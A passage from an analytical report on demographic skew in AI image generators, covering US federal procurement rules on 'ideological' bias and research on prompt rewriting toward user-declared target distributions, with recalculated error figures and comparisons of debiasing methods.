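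The law firm Baker Botts warned that federal officials might treat tests for demographic bias in AI as prohibited ideological content, even though some state laws increasingly require companies to run them. The firm was commenting on a March 2026 GSA draft that named DEI as a forbidden dogma, so the risk is probably smaller under the final clause. Hickok (2026), by contrast, argues in Lawfare that OMB's guidance is too weak because it lets companies evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

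### "A photo of a chief executive" under the rules

The two principles apply fairly clearly to the complaints of February 2024. If someone asks for an image of the Founding Fathers, there are historical facts to get right. The refusals are also easy to test by sending pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name and comparing how often the model refuses. This test needs no reference distribution, because an even-handed model should refuse requests for "a white couple" no more often than requests for "a Chinese couple". OMB's guidance mentions prompt pairs as a way to test for bias on political topics.

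For present-day jobs, the principles don't establish which reference distribution to use. "A photo of a chief executive" is hardly a request for factual information, and a picture of a woman is as truthful an answer as a picture of a man. Accuracy becomes an issue only across many pictures. An official who wanted accurate proportions would probably use the workforce as the reference, but neither the order nor OMB's guidance mentions the workforce or specifies a country or year.

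Leaving the model alone doesn't reliably produce accurate images either. The table compares the shares of women that Seshadri and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, using their "face" prompt, with the US workforce shares from earlier sections.

| Job | Women in workforce | Women in images, no intervention | Workforce gap, no intervention | Workforce gap, half women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
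| Chief executive | 29% | 2.6% | −26.4 points | +21.0 points |
| Programmer | 22.1% | 0.2% | −21.9 points | +27.9 points |
| Nurse | 86.8% | 100% | +13.2 points | −36.8 points |

A prompt rewriter that forced an equal gender split would bring images of chief executives closer to the US workforce than doing nothing would, but it would move images of programmers and nurses further away. A rewriter that aimed at the workforce share would be the most accurate for all three jobs, but it would still have to add "female" to some prompts and "male" to others. The order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and a strict reader could apply that phrase to a rewriter whose only purpose was accuracy. A more generous reader would reply that the order is aimed at manipulation in favour of a dogma, and that matching labour statistics doesn't fit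 that description.

The GSA clause raises the same difficulty. According to Will, contractors have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the output. Suppose a company changes its rewriter so that women's share of the chief executives in its images rises from 3% to 50%. The skew disappears if the reference is equal shares, but if the reference is the workforce, it shrinks only slightly and changes from too few women to too many. An official who regards the unmodified model as neutral would conclude that the company has introduced bias and should have reported it.

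The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgements about who should appear in an image if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company would therefore be safer if its system displayed its target distribution and let the user change it. The company would then have a good argument that it complied, whether the target was the workforce's demographics or an even split.

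## Prompt rewriting towards a declared target

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, University of California, Santa Cruz, April 2026) describes a research prototype that shows users its target distribution and lets them change it. Like OpenAI's products, it rewrites prompts before they reach the image model, but its target is visible, so an auditor can check the images against it. In tests on 30 occupations, it made the distribution of skin tones in the images much more even.

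### From a target to a set of prompts

Suppose a user types "A full-color headshot of a doctor". The system then works in four steps:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares, US statistics, world statistics or a custom distribution.
2. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) looks for statistics on doctors. It returns a list of groups with their shares, its sources and a confidence score.
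3. The language model writes one prompt per group, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
4. The system divides the images among these prompts. If the target share of group i is qᵢ and the user wants N images, the group gets about qᵢ · N of them.

In one illustration, the language model returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other", with a confidence of 0.82. For 50 images, rounding gives 28, 10, 3 and 10, which add up to 51, so the system has to drop one. "Other" is hard to write a prompt for because it has no particular appearance.

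Using a fixed number of prompts for each group is more reliable than adding words at random. If a system added "Black" to each prompt with a probability of 5.8%, about 1 in 20 sets of 50 prompts would not include the word at all (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). With fixed numbers, every set includes three prompts with the word.

No population statistics exist for a prompt such as "a happy person", so the language model must return a confidence of zero. The system then falls back on skin tone and requests equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick types, about 16.7% each, unless the user has set a different fallback. The confidence score comes from the same language model as the statistics, so it can be high when the statistics are wrong. The cited sources are more useful than the score if someone checks them.

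### Alignment error

Nizam and Davis measure the distance between the images and the target with

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the share of images in group i and qᵢ is the target share. They sort skin tones into three bins: light (Fitzpatrick types I and II), medium (III and IV) and dark (V and VI). With equal shares as the target, each bin should hold a third of the images.

In one of their experiments, the images of high-status jobs were 48.2% light, 25.6% medium and 26.2% dark. Measured against equal shares, the error is

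(0.482 − 0.333)² + (0.256 − 0.333)² + (0.262 − 0.333)² ≈ 0.022 + 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.033

The error would be 0 for a perfect match and 0.667 if every image fell into one bin. Because the formula squares the gaps, halving every gap cuts the error by 75%. Percentage reductions in alignment error therefore make a change look larger than it would in percentage points.

### Skew by job status, before and after

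The main experiment used Realistic Vision v5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion for photorealistic pictures. Nizam and Davis chose ten high-status jobs (such as judge and surgeon), ten of moderate status (such as nurse and librarian), and ten of low status (such as janitor and farm worker). They generated 50 images of each job with the plain prompt and 50 more for each target they tested.

With the plain prompts, 69% of the people in high-status jobs had type II skin, and fewer than 2% had type V or VI. In low-status jobs, types V and VI made up over 48% and types I and II 24%. When the target was equal shares, type II fell to 27% of the high-status images, and types V and VI rose to 30%.

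| Model and job status | Error before | Error after | Reduction, recalculated | Reduction, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, high | 0.179 | 0.023 | 87% | 87.2% |
| Realistic Vision, moderate | 0.122 | 0.027 | 78% | 77.9% |
| Realistic Vision, low | 0.087 | 0.039 | 55% | 55.2% |
| Realistic Vision, average | 0.129 | 0.030 | 77% | 76.7% |
| SDXL Turbo, average | 0.147 | 0.013 | 91% | 91.1% |
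| Stable Diffusion 1.5, average | 0.039 | 0.012 | 69% | 68.6% |
| DALL·E 2, high | 0.0371 | 0.0168 | 55% | 80.3% |
| DALL·E 2, moderate | 0.0265 | 0.0029 | 89% | 64.2% |
| DALL·E 2, low | 0.0240 | 0.0002 | 99% | 82.1% |
| DALL·E 2, average | 0.029 | 0.007 | 77% | 77.3% |

*Errors from Nizam and Davis, measured against equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. The recalculated DALL·E 2 average uses the three rows above it.*

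The average error for Realistic Vision fell from 0.129 to 0.030, which corresponds to roughly halving the typical gap. For DALL·E 2, the published percentages for the three status groups don't match the errors beside them. In the recalculated figures, rewriting helped least with high-status jobs, where the published column shows one of its larger improvements.

The error of 0.179 is also hard to reconcile with the shares that Nizam and Davis report. If at least 69% of the high-status images were light and under 2% were dark, the error was at least 0.227. Averaging the error for each job instead of pooling the images can't explain the gap, because that can only raise the figure. The true improvement for these jobs may therefore be larger than the table shows.

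Some of the remaining error may be due to chance. A generator equally likely to produce an image in each of the three bins would still have an average error of 0.013 in sets of 50 images. If the published errors were calculated for each job and then averaged, SDXL Turbo's result after rewriting is about as good as random sampling allows.

The four models were old by 2026, but newer ones are still skewed. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found that almost all the people GPT Image 1.5 generated for prompts such as "a person" had type I or II skin.

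### A target in race, a result in skin tone

For occupations, "equal shares" meant equal shares of the racial groups the language model listed, because labour statistics record race, not skin tone. The errors in the table instead measure how evenly the images covered three skin tone bins. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that race and skin tone don't correspond one to one.

Suppose the target is a quarter each of White, Asian, Hispanic and Black people, and the image model follows every prompt perfectly. If it draws the White and Asian people with light skin, the Hispanic people with medium skin and the Black people with dark skin, the bins hold 50%, 25% and 25%. The alignment error is then 0.042, although the images match the declared target exactly. A different list of groups could lower the error without making the system work any better.

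One stress test shows that a racial target only loosely determines skin tone. Nizam and Davis set a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people for high-status jobs. Of the 50 images, 43 had the darkest skin type and none had the next two darkest, types IV and V. If 40 of the images showed Black people, as the target required, at least 33 of those had the darkest type. The system followed the target closely enough to change the images dramatically, but gave Black people almost no range of skin tones.

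The fallback is a cleaner test because its target is also defined by skin tone. Before rewriting, over 80% of the images for prompts such as "a smiling person" showed type I or II skin, while "a person suspected of a crime" produced mostly darker skin. With the fallback, each skin type's share of the crime-related images was within 2 percentage points of the 16.7% target.

All these results depend on software that classified skin by its colour in the picture. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested this kind of method on images with deliberately varied lighting, and it chose the correct category out of six only 24.8% of the time. Headshots usually have steadier lighting, so the method probably did better here. But if a rewritten prompt also made the picture dimmer, the software could record that as darker skin.

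Nizam and Davis also never scored the system against actual workforce shares. The closest target they used was an "intermediate" one, halfway between the retrieved statistics and equal shares, which produced the 0.033 in the example above. The experiments therefore show that users can move the images towards a chosen mix, but not that users who ask for a job's real proportions will get them.

### Three other ways to change the mix

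Nizam and Davis compared their system with three earlier methods on Realistic Vision.

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Nizam and Davis | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

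*Alignment errors from Nizam and Davis, with equal shares of light, medium and dark skin as the target.*

EntiGen adds the same ethical statement to every prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their skin color", and deliberately names no group. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, used these statements to test how generators respond and don't recommend them as a practical way to reduce bias. The gender version reversed one skew, with Stable Diffusion drawing more female than male police officers. Even an irrelevant addition, "if honesty is the best policy", changed some of the results.

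*ITI-GEN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces words with example pictures, because skin tones are hard to describe precisely. The method starts with about 25 reference photos for each category, such as each skin tone, and CLIP turns the photos into lists of numbers. It then learns three artificial "words" for each category, adjusting them until the difference between two categories' prompts points in the same direction as the difference between their average photos. A second rule keeps each new prompt close in meaning to the original. To get equal shares, the system uses each category's artificial words equally often.

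*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) steers the model as it removes noise from the image, towards one description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". A random draw decides the direction for each image. The user sets the probabilities, which can be 50–50, 70–30 or taken from a country's job statistics. In the paper's own test on 150 occupations, this brought the typical share of women to within 4 percentage points of half. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it doesn't work on a product that only accepts prompts.

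Fair Diffusion was clearly the strongest of the three, and it beat Nizam and Davis's own system on moderate-status jobs, although they write that theirs had the lowest error in every group. Fair Diffusion made the results for low-status jobs worse. Its push starts from whatever the model would draw by default, so it may be too weak to give light skin to a farm worker the model would have drawn with dark skin.

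### Why two methods made the skew worse

EntiGen and ITI-GEN both produced too many people with dark skin. With EntiGen, 77.9% of the people in high-status jobs and 92.9% of those in low-status jobs had type V or VI skin. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions, which seldom mention light skin in pictures of, say, doctors, because it is the default, but more often mention dark skin. They argue that prompts for dark skin therefore change the images strongly, while prompts for light skin hardly change them.

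This can explain some skew, but not a result as extreme as EntiGen's. Imagine a model that always obeys "dark skin" and ignores the words for light and medium skin, so that those prompts produce its usual mix. If a system asks for each tone in a third of the images, the share with dark skin will be

1/3 + 2/3 · d

where d is the usual share. For low-status jobs, d is about 0.48 and the result is 65%. For high-status jobs, d is below 0.02 and the result is about 35%, almost exactly the target. Ignoring a request for light skin does little harm when the model draws light skin anyway.

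EntiGen's statement also contains no word for light or dark skin. More likely, the phrase "skin color" itself shifts the images towards dark skin, perhaps because it tends to appear in captions about people who aren't White. Every prompt contains the phrase, so every image shifts in the same direction.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues had also found that EntiGen's approach could increase skew. On a scale from 0 (an even split between pale and other skin) to 0.693 (all images on one side), Stable Diffusion scored 0.308 without intervention and 0.644 with an ethical statement. ITI-GEN scored 0, but CLIP had both guided its learning and labelled the results. Its failure in Nizam and Davis's test may be due to the different model, the different skin tone measure or the way they set it up. Caption wording is a less obvious explanation, since ITI-GEN describes each tone with artificial words learned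 from photos.

There is independent evidence that models respond unevenly to skin tone words, but the direction varies. Lu asked three models for people with each of six skin tones, 200 images per tone. When asked for pale skin, FLUX.1-dev produced it in only 49 of 200 images, while SDXL had trouble with dark skin. Other words in the prompt also affected skin tone. FLUX.1-dev produced pale skin in 33 of 40 images when the prompt mentioned snow or night, and skin tended to be darker than requested when the prompt mentioned braided hair.

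An allocation system can therefore request the right number of each group and still get the wrong images. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a similar system that generates a series of images to fit a user's target and also depends on which skin tones the image model can draw. One remedy is to measure how often each prompt succeeds and request more of the tones that fail. If light-skin prompts work half the time and the failures all show medium skin, doubling the light-skin prompts gives the right number of light-skinned people, provided the system requests fewer people with medium skin.

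### Asking for diversity without giving numbers

Many users would simply ask for diverse people. Raza, Powers and colleagues tested this approach on five models and five jobs in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*. They generated ten images from a plain prompt such as "A CEO in an office" and ten more after adding an explicit diversity instruction. At least two people labelled each image.

| Model and job | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White people, plain prompt | White people, diversity prompt |
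|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 Image, CEO | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Grok-2 Image, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 100% | 100% | 90% | 83% |

*Selected results from Raza and colleagues. The shares of White people leave out anyone the labellers did not classify as White, Black or Asian.*

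The nurses in SDXL Turbo's images went from all White to all Black, which is no more varied. Each result comes from only ten images, so small changes could easily be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a change from no women to only women.

Across all 25 combinations of model and job, the instruction replaced many of the old skews with new ones of about the same size. Women's average share rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split hardly changed, from 37.0 to 36.6 percentage points. White people's average share fell from 56% to 15%, below the 33% that equal shares of the three racial groups would give.

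A single portrait can't be diverse, so a model that receives "show diverse people" with each separate request has no way to balance the set. It may instead treat "diverse" as a description of the person and draw a Black woman every time. Fixed allocation avoids this by specifying who should appear in each image, based on the total number of images needed.

General instructions don't always overshoot. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) tested FairPro, which changes the standing instructions for the language model inside some newer image generators. FairPro reduced measured bias in Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5 while keeping details the user had specified, such as the gender in "a male art teacher".

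### Does meeting the target make the images fair?

A low alignment error shows only that the images match the target. If a user set a target of 100% light skin for judges and the system delivered it, the error would be zero. Nizam and Davis recognise this and warn that people could use the system to exclude groups. They claim to make the choice of target visible, not to show that the target is right. *FairGen* (2025) likewise presents a method that can maintain any distribution and leaves which one is fair out of scope.

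Even a good target covers only the attributes it names. A set of images of doctors could have equal shares of each skin tone while all the dark-skinned doctors were women, or wore cheaper clothes. Adding racial terms to prompts can cause such side effects, as BiasIG's results for tennis players showed, but Nizam and Davis didn't test for them.

A declared target makes disagreement easier to settle. If a set of images has too few Black doctors, an auditor who knows the target can tell whether the user asked for too few or the generator failed to draw them. If the target were hidden, the auditor could see only the shortage. Smith and colleagues want researchers to also explain why they chose a target and what trade-offs it involves.

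### Who should choose?

The person making the picture usually knows best what it is for. A newsroom editor illustrating an article on today's workforce may want realistic proportions, while a careers service may want to show a higher proportion of women among engineers than there is now. Friedrich and colleagues discuss deliberate over-representation as a way to draw attention to discrimination, but don't recommend a particular proportion.

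*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for choosing the target distribution. The user adds an attribute such as ethnicity, sees a bar chart of the images generated so far, and drags the bars to the desired shares. In a test with 20 participants, the interface worked better than ordinary prompting and two automatic methods.

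The software still influences the result. In one example about doctors, a language model suggests five ethnic groups and the user adds "Native American". A "Balance" button then gives each group an equal share, so a sixth of the doctors would be Native American. A user who wanted variety might click the button without meaning to choose that proportion.

User choice also won't necessarily reduce stereotypes. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, used a language model to rewrite prompts for DALL·E 3, Midjourney and a Stability AI generator. This cut their stereotype score for occupations by 69%, but the 17 people they interviewed often found the stereotypical pictures closer to what they had expected. If people choose what looks familiar, a system that follows their choices will reproduce the skew.

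Most people who want a picture of a doctor will probably never set a target, so the default matters more than the range of options. The product's developer has to choose that default, and should publish and justify it. Nizam and Davis's fallback of equal representation of skin tones is such a choice, even though they describe it as "demographically neutral".

The people depicted also have an interest in how they appear, which the user and developer may not share. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a way to take their preferences into account. The researchers worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation collected 400 photographs showing how its members want to appear, and a chosen representative rated generated images from 1 to 5. A model trained on these ratings predicted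 the representatives' judgements better than standard image scores did, but it was unreliable for one organisation that had supplied fewer than the planned 300 ratings.

These organisations judged how images portrayed their members, which a count can't measure. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted braille displays to be drawn correctly. It also wanted pictures of blind students in school and at work, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. Its ratings could help a developer reject a demeaning picture of a blind teacher, but the developer would still need a reference distribution to decide how many of the teachers a generator depicts should be blind.
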